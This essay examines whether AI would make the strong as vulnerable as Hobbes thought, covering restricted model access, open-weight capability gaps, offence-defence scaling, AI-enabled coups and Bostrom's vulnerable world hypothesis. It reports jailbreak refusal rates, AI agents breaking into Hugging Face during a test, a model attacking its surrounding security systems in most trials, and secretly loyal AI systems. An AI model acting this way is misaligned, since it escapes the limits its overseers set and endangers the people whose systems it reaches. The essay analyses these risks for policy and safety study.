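Better weapons for the weak do not make the strong more vulnerable if the strong improve their defences by more. Hobbes's argument depends on the strongest man remaining vulnerable, but in chapter 31 of *Leviathan* he considers a "man of power irresistible", who would have no reason not to rule and defend everyone as he saw fit. Chapter 15 of *De Cive* defines such power as enough that everyone else "with joyned forces could not have resisted him". People gave up their natural right to rule one another because none of them could enforce it safely, so a man who could enforce it would have no reason to give it up.

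Hobbes used this argument to explain God's right to rule. He did not think any human had such power because, as he writes in chapter 13, the weakest can kill even the strongest.

Irresistible power requires more than safety. A ruler in a perfect bunker might be safe from everyone and still unable to make anyone obey him. But safety alone would remove his reason for treating the weak as equals, since they could no longer threaten his life. AI might therefore undermine Hobbes's argument by protecting the strong, even if it made nobody irresistible.

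### Who can use the strongest models?

A few companies now decide who may use the most dangerous abilities of the strongest models. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in September 2026, it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. It planned to extend access later to network defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else gets a version that OpenAI has trained to refuse such work.

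OpenAI tested these refusals with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however. OpenAI also monitors requests and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so a persistent attacker might lose his account before succeeding.

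The limits affect defenders too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A large bank may get special access, but a small hospital probably has nobody to apply for it. Restricted access thus favours the strong in two ways, because it keeps the best tools from weak attackers and gives them to well-connected defenders first. It does less to stop a state that can steal a model, and Anthropic considers such theft a real danger for Mythos 5.

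### How quickly do open-weight models catch up?

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can no longer ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove the safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated 32-step attack on a company, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the long attack. For open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

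The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the long attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months that year across many kinds of test. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so it may be nearly eight months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A later Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers still found it far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

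The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models at hacking. If that gap held, an open-weight model with Astra's abilities would appear in about March or April 2027. But AISI warns that past gaps do not show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps closed models made in 2026.

A lag of a few months protects people who can use it to repair their systems. A software company with early access to a closed model can find and fix a flaw before an equally capable open-weight model exists. The lag doesn't help the owner of an outdated refrigerator controller that nobody is going to repair. Even a fast repair leaves users exposed until they receive it. In another test that Epoch AI reported in October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into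 working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The model did not have to be as good as the one that found the flaws, because the fixes contained much of the information it needed.

The lag also matters more in some contests than in others. A hacker has to beat a defender, so having a better model helps the defender. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed model can complete cyber tasks 1.8 times as long as a model four months behind it, and 2.8 times as long as one seven months behind. But someone who wants to make a pathogen has to overcome the difficulty of the work itself. If good enough advice would let him do it, he only has to wait until an open-weight model can give it. The closed models will be better by then, but that will help his victims only if somebody has used them to improve detection, vaccines or other defences.

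Running a large open-weight model still takes expensive computers, which an organised group can rent more easily than a poor individual. But this obstacle does not last long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models within a year of their release.

Weak defenders also gain from these models. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that the same defences can stop millions of other attacks. A critic in the article calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a criminal gang can.

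### What happens when both sides get stronger?

AI will increase what attackers and defenders can do, and the side that benefits may change as their capabilities grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale*, note that scholars often describe the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio, such as $3 of attack for every $1 of defence. This assumes that doubling both budgets leaves the balance unchanged. But a wall along half a border is nearly useless, since an invader can walk round it, while a wall twice as long can close the border. In 1940, Germany went round the Maginot Line, France's chain of eastern forts, by invading through Belgium.

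Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program contains *N* unknown flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. If each side searches at random, the attacker will find, on average, *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* flaws that the defender has missed. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender finds as many | Usable flaws if the defender finds four times as many |
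|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 25 | 18.75 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When the two sides are equally good at finding flaws, more effort by both helps the attacker until each has found half of them, and then it helps the defender. This is because the two rarely find the same flaws at first, but later the defender has few left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling". If the defender has four times the attacker's ability, the attacker never has more than about six usable flaws, and has none once it has found 25.

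The table is less reassuring for a defender who could be ruined by a single flaw. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has a 99 per cent chance of having found the one the defender missed. A weak attacker who finds only 10 has a 10 per cent chance. The strong are therefore safest if they search almost everything and also keep their best tools away from their enemies, which is one reason restricted access matters.

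Two of the model's assumptions strongly affect its results. The first is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour the defender. The second is that nobody adds new flaws. Programmers add them all the time, so a defender can reach the safe end of the table only by finding flaws faster than they appear.

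Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported signs that AI was finding software flaws at scale, with a jump in disclosures after Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A rich browser company may therefore be approaching the point where more AI on both sides makes its product safer. Neglected hospital software is probably still near the top of the table, where more AI on both sides helps the attacker.

For some weapons, more investment by both sides may never start to favour the defender. In a standard model of missile defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, *A* missiles attack a target, the defender divides *D* interceptors equally among them, and each interceptor has a probability *P* of success. If every missile that gets through hits, the expected number of hits is *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*). With one interceptor per missile and an 80 per cent success rate, on average 2 missiles out of 10 hit, and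 200 out of 1,000, so more spending by both sides only increases the damage. Drones might be different, because defensive drones can hover around a target and destroy several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

They leave pathogens for future work. Contagion may favor the defender there, since an epidemic can shrink even if the defender doesn't prevent every infection.

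These models take both sides' spending as given, but a frightened defender can spend more. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* argues that although accurate rifles let an assassin shoot an American president from half a kilometre away, it would have been a mistake to predict a great increase in assassinations, because the Secret Service could adapt. Jones and Olken found a long fall in assassination risk, which fits this argument because weapons improved over the same period. But ordinary citizens and poor states have no such agency to adapt on their behalf.

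### Watching plotters and tracing attacks

A ruler can prevent secret machination by learning about the plot in time. This used to take a great many people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 people in the country, and even more informants. AI can transcribe calls, read messages and follow faces across thousands of cameras, so a government could watch its people as closely with a much smaller staff.

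However, plotters are rare, which makes them hard to pick out. In the earlier country of 100 million adults, 1,000 want to kill as many people as possible. A program that detected 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 of everyone else would report 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Only about 1 in 100 of the people it flagged would be dangerous. AI could also help by examining the people flagged more closely than any police force could before. But a careful plotter who avoids phones and tells nobody leaves much less to examine, and an AI adviser running on his own computer would be less likely to expose him than any human accomplice.

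Deterrence depends on tracing an attack to someone who can be punished. The FBI failed to identify Kaczynski for 17 years, until his brother recognised his ideas and phrases in a manifesto published in newspapers. A program that compared the manifesto with other writings might have identified him without his brother's help if it had some of his earlier work. Investigators of the anthrax letters took almost seven years to settle on Ivins, who died before a trial. For engineered organisms, software can now search the genetic sequence for a laboratory's habits. In a public competition in 2020, the best program identified the right laboratory on its first guess about 80% of the time. But the competition used laboratories that had already published many sequences, and a beginner in a rented room would have no such record.

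Hacking may become easier to trace as attacks grow larger. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a suggestion by Lindsay, who studied Stuxnet, that hiding may eventually become harder relative to tracing, which would favour defenders. A hacker who attacks fifty power stations has fifty chances to make a mistake. But AI lets him imitate another group's methods or language and send investigators after the wrong country.

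Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened, although the attackers were OpenAI's own agents running in its own test. A government attacked in this way by a rival country's company might have to decide whether to retaliate before the company itself understood what had happened. Even if every attack could be traced, the threat of retaliation would not deter an attacker who expects to die.

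### Machines in place of guards and soldiers

A ruler with better surveillance is still vulnerable to the people who run it. In *Behemoth*, Hobbes considers the claim that an army can force people to obey the law, and asks, "But what shall force the army?" In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he warns that soldiers' love for a disloyal commander is "a dangerous thing to sovereign power". Experience supports him. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as officers and ministers removed 205 of them, or about two-thirds.

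Even a dictator has needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out his orders, and they can stop him by refusing. In August 1991, special forces in Moscow declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could free a ruler from this dependence by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

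They worry that a leader could have AI systems built to obey him regardless of the law, or that someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the whole state. They also worry about a few people having sole access to the most capable models. Restricting access keeps dangerous abilities from gangs, but it also concentrates them in the hands of company executives and officials.

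A ruler with a loyal machine army might pass the test in *De Cive* within his own country, since his subjects could not resist him even together. He would also escape the check on wars of extermination that Jaede found, because he would no longer need his subjects' obedience. His footman and generals could no longer kill him, though his country's enemies still could, with a missile or a disease.

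Machine guards might all betray a ruler at once. Suppose he has 100 human guards, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of turning on him in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 9.5 per cent. If he replaces them with 100 copies of one AI system, and the yearly chance that someone corrupts the system is also 1 in 1,000, the risk falls to 0.1 per cent, but all 100 guards turn together when it happens. One human traitor might kill the ruler, while an attacker who controlled every guard could take over the state. The engineer who updates the system would be in a position to betray the ruler, as the king's footman once was.

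The system might also disobey without anyone corrupting it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but good behaviour in a test is limited evidence of how a system would behave when guarding a palace during a crisis. Rulers have long controlled human guards with pay and the threat of execution, and neither would have much effect on a machine.

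### Finding a small state's nuclear missiles

North Korea can threaten American cities only if some of its missiles would survive an attack. A small nuclear state can hide missiles on trucks, which move between tunnels and look like other traffic from above. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces harder to protect. AI could speed this up by searching huge numbers of satellite images and radio signals for the few that reveal a missile. It might also detect the faint traces of a submarine, although the ocean is far larger than North Korea's road network and much harder to see into.

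An invented example shows roughly how good the search would have to be. A small state has 20 mobile missiles. A stronger enemy has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one, destroys 90 per cent of those it finds, and intercepts half of the rest after launch. On average, 5.5 missiles reach their targets. If AI raises the chance of finding each missile to 95 per cent, the average falls to about 1.5, but the chance that none gets through is still only 22 per cent. Even an enemy that found 99 per cent of the missiles, destroyed 99 per cent of those and intercepted 80 per cent of the rest would have about an 8 per cent chance of losing at least one city. Gallois's small state could probably still deter an invasion with that threat, unless the attacker had a great deal to gain or was acting out of great fear.

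The calculation treats each missile separately, which may overstate the attacker's chances. If the small state built good decoys, one mistake in the AI system could make it overlook many real missiles at once.

Interception also becomes less effective as the attacker launches more missiles. The United States has had 44 interceptors designed to stop a small number of long-range missiles from a country like North Korea, and they have hit their targets in slightly more than half of their tests. If each has a 55 per cent chance of success and the defender fires four at each of 11 missiles, the missile-defence formula predicts that an average of 0.45 missiles would get through. If North Korea launches 22, the defender has only two interceptors for each, and the average rises tenfold, to about 4.5. AI might improve the interceptors' aim or help to distinguish warheads from decoys, but the richer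 state would still have to buy more interceptors whenever the poorer one built more missiles.

Finding a small state's missiles could be dangerous for the strong state too. A small state that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early, or to let junior officers fire them if they lose contact with the capital. Its enemy, knowing this, has a reason to attack first. Second-strike weapons had removed most of the case for such anticipation, and a search that could find almost all of them would bring it back. The result might be war while both states could still do each other terrible harm.

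### New things to attack

A state that used AI to watch its people, guard its leaders and search for missiles would also give its enemies new targets. AI systems run in large data centres, which cannot move and need a constant supply of electricity. A group too weak to defeat an army might be able to damage a data centre or its power lines. It could also try to deceive the AI systems, for example by planting false material in their training data.

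A failure can spread far when many organisations depend on the same product. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to software that protects their computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world and grounded thousands of flights. No attacker was involved, but an enemy who corrupted an AI system that ran both a country's border defences and its police communications could make both fail at once.

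A strong state can reduce this danger by using several suppliers, spreading out its data centres and training people to take over by hand. But it would then need human guards and operators again, and some of them would have the access that Hobbes's plotters relied on.

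## How does equal vulnerability differ from the vulnerable world hypothesis?

Hobbes asked whether the strongest person is safe from the weakest. The vulnerable world hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), concerns whether civilization is safe from anyone. It could be true even if the strongest people were perfectly safe in bunkers. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both start from people who can kill and end with a case for stronger government.

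### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually give people capabilities with which devastation becomes "extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is a world order with three features:

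- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
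- People and states have diverse motives. Many mainly want things like money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world's gross domestic product lasting more than a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. Bostrom notes that, as a share of world population, this is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression fell far short of his economic threshold, since by the estimate he gives, the world economy shrank by at most 15 per cent and soon regained most of the loss.

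Under the hypothesis, civilization could still avoid devastation by leaving the semi-anarchic condition in time, which for Bostrom means far stronger policing and global governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Easy nukes and easy epidemics

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines a world in which building a bomb required only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, instead of scarce plutonium or enriched uranium.

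In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot keep the secret. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he has to tell them why, which spreads the knowledge, and if he says nothing, they will discover it themselves. A government ban on nuclear physics would make people wonder what the government was hiding. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who "want to see what would happen" to destroy many cities once the secret is out. In his optimistic version, the survivors leave the cities and do without glass and electricity, while governments execute people for possessing banned materials.

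In this scenario, many people acting separately could devastate civilization even if none of them could do it alone. One person would find it very difficult to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught, but hundreds of people could each destroy one city without ever having heard of each other. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

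The easier an attack is, the less harm each one has to do for the world to be vulnerable. Bostrom shows this with two scenarios in which a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to make a weapon. In "moderately easy nukes", the weapon is a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", it is a biological agent that can kill billions of people from a single release. He thinks the first scenario might not quite be a civilizational vulnerability, although it would make well-resourced terrorists much more dangerous. He thinks the second would be one, and that civilization would probably end within a few years.

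To see why, suppose that 20 teams succeed each year and each bomb kills 50,000 people. A million people would die every year, but it would take 1,200 years to kill 1.2 billion. In the biological scenario, the first success would be enough to kill that many. Bombs might reach the economic part of Bostrom's threshold much sooner. If people abandoned large cities after the first twenty explosions, world GDP could fall by half even though most people were still alive. Such a collapse would resemble the loss of industry in Hobbes's state of nature.

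A team of five also has to stay together for a year. If each of the leader's four recruits had a 20 per cent chance of quitting or going to the police, the plot would have only a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of surviving. An AI system that did the recruits' work would remove this obstacle, so it could make a moderately easy weapon easier to build without changing the weapon itself.

### How many people would attack?

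The danger in a Type-1 scenario depends on how many people are able to attack and how likely each is to do it. Suppose one capable person in 100,000 would attack in a given year. If 10,000 people are capable, the expected number of attempts is 0.1 a year, or one a decade. If 10 million are capable, it is 100 a year, even though nobody has become more violent.

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same multiplication to estimate how long a civilization would last if a single attack could end it. If *E* people can attack and each has a yearly chance *P* of doing so, the probability of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. In the example above, the median is seven years if 10,000 people can attack and two and a half days if 10 million can.

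To estimate *E* for biotechnology, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) combines this number with a yearly chance of one in a million per person and gets a median survival time of 3.8 years. With 2,755 capable people or groups and the same chance for each, the median would be 251 years.

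These figures should not be taken as forecasts. If the first were right, civilization would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of surviving the eleven years since 2015. More likely, few of these scientists could make and spread such a disease, or their chance of trying is far below one in a million. Sotos counts only people who can complete every stage of an attack, and publishing papers on genetics is weak evidence of that ability.

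The yearly chance of an attack may also differ from person to person. Suppose the first 10,000 people with the ability are specialists whose careers and characters make them ten times less likely to attack than other people. The expected number of attempts then starts at 0.01 a year instead of 0.1. If the ability spreads to 10 million ordinary people, the number still rises to 100, so the increase is 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Amodei fears that AI will break this link between ability and restraint.

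If the link held for the newcomers too, perhaps because learning the skill still took years of disciplined study, 10 million people would make 10 attempts a year instead of 100. To keep the number at 0.1, only one capable person in 100 million could attack each year. The share of capable people who attack would have to fall by a factor of a thousand to cancel a thousandfold increase in their number.

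Ability and malice can also be correlated. Sotos mentions someone who acquires the skill specifically to end civilization, so their chance of attacking is 1. If 50 of the 10 million had learned for that reason, they would add 50 attempts, however peaceful everyone else was. If AI let people acquire the ability whenever they wanted it, the number of capable people would matter less than the number who wished to attack.

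Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to an apocalyptic residual that nobody can deter. He argues that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If a new weapon lets an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom thinks it might be roughly as likely to let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. These possibilities span nearly four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the weapon's power falls within a particular twofold range, which is about 8 per cent of the full range on a logarithmic scale.

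Even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, 100 attempts a year would produce one success a decade on average. The world could survive that for a very long time if the weapon were an easy nuke, but if it were the biological agent, half of all civilizations in that position would be gone within seven years.

### When ordinary governments have a reason to strike

A Type-2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so, even if none of them has extreme motives. Bostrom's example is a different Cold War in which nuclear submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroys other weapons over a wide area, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would escape fairly lightly, or at least believe that it would, and the other side would be destroyed. Bostrom writes that "mutual fear could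 easily trigger a dash to all-out war". An AI system that could find nearly all of an enemy's missiles would bring the real world closer to this situation.

A Type-1 vulnerability increases the number of possible attackers, while a Type-2a vulnerability increases the chance that each one attacks. Two governments that each had a 5 per cent chance per year of striking first would produce 0.1 expected attacks per year, the same as 10,000 people who each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of attacking. Bostrom points out that a handful of nuclear powers would not be very alarming if only one in a million of the actors who could launch a nuclear strike would choose to.

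The two cases differ in whether the attackers influence each other. Sotos's formula treats them as independent. That assumption may be roughly right for isolated fanatics, although Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would give others the idea. It is clearly wrong for two frightened governments, since each becomes more likely to strike when it thinks the other is about to.

### Comparing Hobbes and Bostrom

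The main differences are these:

| | Hobbes's state of nature | Type-1 | Type-2a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can attack? | Everyone | Many individuals or small groups | A few powerful actors |
| Who must be exposed? | Everyone, including the strongest | Enough people for civilization to be devastated | Enough people for civilization to be devastated |
| Why do they attack? | Fear, gain or glory | Extreme motives that few people have | Fear, gain or other ordinary motives |
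| Do they want to live? | Usually | Often not enough to be deterred | Usually |

Equal vulnerability can exist without a Type-1 vulnerability. A cheap weapon that could kill any one person, however well guarded, but never more than one, would put every ruler within the lethal reach of every subject. If one person in 100,000 used it each year, about 80,000 people would die, less than a fifth of the number murdered each year now. The apocalyptic residual could not devastate civilization with it. Hobbes would expect many more deaths, because people would start to strike first out of fear, but these attackers would have ordinary motives.

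A world can also be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense without everyone in it being equally vulnerable. Suppose small groups everywhere could release a deadly disease, but the governments and citizens of rich countries had a vaccine. If the disease killed 1.5 billion people in the rest of the world, Bostrom's threshold would be met. The strongest rulers would be safe, so the disease would give them no Hobbesian reason to accept a common authority. They might accept one out of compassion or to protect their trade, but Hobbes's argument was not supposed to rely on the compassion of the strong.

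The difference in motives matters just as much. Hobbes's killer attacks because he is afraid or wants something, and he will stop if a sovereign can protect and punish him. Bostrom argues that when a technology is destructive enough, deterrence is inadequate against the apocalyptic residual, even if every user were certain to get caught. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that if advanced AI capabilities spread to terrorists, mutual assured destruction will not work, and people will have to defend against each weapon directly. However, some attackers on Bostrom's list are closer to Hobbes's, such as an extortionist who threatens a city and presumably hopes to live and spend the money.

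Hobbes and Bostrom also have different ideas of anarchy. In a note, Bostrom distinguishes his semi-anarchic condition from the anarchy between states that international relations scholars discuss. His condition also includes a lack of control over individuals, since rape and murder continue even in well-run states. Hobbes knew that such crimes continue under government, as his remark about locked chests shows. A commonwealth can survive a few murderers, but it might not in a world with a Type-1 vulnerability.

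Type-2a is closer to Hobbes. Bostrom's governments strike first out of fear, as Hobbes's individuals do, and he adds that they would be even more likely to do so if a first strike brought large economic gains. He also mentions national reputation as a cause of war. Fear, gain and reputation correspond to distrust, competition and glory, the three causes of quarrel Hobbes names in *Leviathan*. But in Type-2a the weakest man need not be able to kill the strongest. If only two superpowers can destroy each other, they are equally vulnerable to one another, as Gauthier thought the nuclear powers were becoming, but everyone else is at their mercy.

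For individuals, the closest match may be Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, in which many actors have incentives to do slightly damaging things that together devastate civilization. Bostrom illustrates it mainly with climate change, but another of his examples is a "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join it and so keeps growing. The mob is an extreme form of Hobbes's confederacy with others. In Hobbes's state of nature, too, people kill from ordinary motives and each killing does little harm to the world as a whole, but together the killings make trade and industry collapse. The match is imperfect because Bostrom's vulnerability appears only at some level of technology, whereas Hobbes thought the fragility of the human body was enough.

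Type-1 is therefore the least Hobbesian of the three, although it is the one that most resembles current fears about AI and lone attackers.

### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

In a 2018 reply to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that guns, germs, hacking and other technologies let small groups do more and more damage. People often warn of this trend, but he had never seen a data series that showed it for any of these harms. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the lethality of weapons rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

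Kelly's claim is too strong, but not absurd. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner and killed the 149 other people on board, which nobody could have done in ancient Rome. But in 2003 an arsonist killed 192 people in a South Korean subway with fire, one of the oldest weapons.

Recent evidence on hacking partly supports Hanson, who asked about harm. AISI's measurements of cyber tasks now provide a data series for ability, but the NCSC's count of serious attacks in Britain fell while the models were improving. Sandberg points out that the need for large support teams has kept powerful weapons away from small groups. That may not last, because AI might do the support teams' work, as it did most of the work for GTG-1002.

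A flat trend is also weak evidence against a sudden discovery. Someone who had plotted the damage done by single bombs up to July 1945 would not have predicted Hiroshima. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns what some future technology will allow, so the lack of a trend counts mainly against the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable.

Several recent works give reasons to expect such a trend without measuring one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in biology, because pathogens multiply before anyone can develop a cure, and in critical infrastructure, because defenders have to find every weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, citing one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, but adding that many questions remain open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*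 doubts that defence can work against every weapon of mass destruction. Defence has to meet that standard to prevent bio-doom, where one failure is enough, but it would not have to in a world with less destructive weapons.

Hanson's other worry is that extreme cases make bad policy, as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", because a small chance of disaster from too little government is hard to weigh against a small chance of disaster from too much. He also criticises Bostrom for leaving out new dangers that stronger government might create. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the disadvantages of stronger government and gives no overall verdict. These objections don't count against the hypothesis itself, because the world could be vulnerable even if every way of protecting it were worse than the risk.

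### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but does not think people can test it in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. If someone invented a cheap weapon that destroyed humanity, that would show that such weapons exist, but not that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a range.

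Nielsen argues that many people assume a friendly world without giving reasons. He describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. The idea that someone could burn the whole surface with a little oxygen and a strong spark would seem absurd until chemists understood magnesium, and afterwards almost anyone could do it. Nielsen admits he has not checked the chemistry in detail. The example shows only that a civilization could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it, which is not evidence that ours does.

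It also helps Nielsen answer the optimistic argument that if some simple arrangement of ordinary matter could destroy the world, it would have done so by chance already. He replies that arrangements arise at random in nature and only a tiny fraction have occurred, whereas a person who understands the science can search in the right place. By the same reasoning, AI that speeds up research might lead to dangerous discoveries sooner, though it could do the same for protective ones.

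Nielsen adds that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity. A world can therefore become vulnerable without any new weapon, for example if a country lets its vaccine factories close.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković criticises Bostrom's picture of invention as a lottery. Technologies build on each other, so researchers could try to map them and find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. This might work for variations on known weapons. But a map detailed enough to identify a black ball might also show people how to make it. Nielsen worries that merely naming some dangerous technologies is almost enough to bring them about.

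Ćirković also objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group, because he thinks totalitarian repression creates many of its members. He illustrates this with Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. If harsh surveillance doubled the share of capable people who would attack, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, the 10 million capable people in the earlier example would make 200 attempts a year instead of 100. A novel is poor evidence that this would happen, but the idea makes Bostrom's attackers more like Hobbes's, who are dangerous largely because of the conditions they live in.

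Other critics object to how the hypothesis frames the problem. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant approach to existential risk reflects values most people do not share and suits the interests of elites who help create the danger. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) regard Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example of uncritically applying the logic of national security to the whole planet. They warn that talk of protecting "humanity" can hide large differences in who causes a risk and who suffers from it.

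The second criticism identifies a gap in Bostrom's definition, though neither criticism shows that the hypothesis is false. His threshold is based on total deaths and lost income worldwide, so an attack that killed all ten million people in a small country would fall far short of it, and a disaster could exceed it without harming any great power. Bull's objection that some states are much more vulnerable than others therefore also applies to a vulnerable world.

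## Would equal vulnerability justify a more powerful sovereign?

Hobbes derived the need for a sovereign from the ability of the weak to kill the strong. If AI did give the weak that ability, people might seem to need a more powerful sovereign. That could mean either a government with more power to police dangerous individuals and groups among its own people, or an authority over governments that could respond to dangerous small states.

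The case for stronger policing within states is separate from the case for a world authority over them. Bostrom points out that a government with perfect control of its own territory may still have strong reasons to attack another state, and that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. Stronger policing could therefore make wars worse. And a world authority that inspected every missile base would not detect somebody growing a pathogen in a rented laboratory.

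Deterrence also works better against small states than against individuals who can hide or expect to die. Stronger states may therefore be able to deter a small state without authority over it, at least while few states have the weapon. This is probably why recent arguments for more power are mostly about policing.

### Huemer's argument for an intrusive state

In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer sets out an argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer. He worries that everyone, especially government officials, may need to be closely monitored at all times. Despite the title, he does not defend prison camps or censorship.

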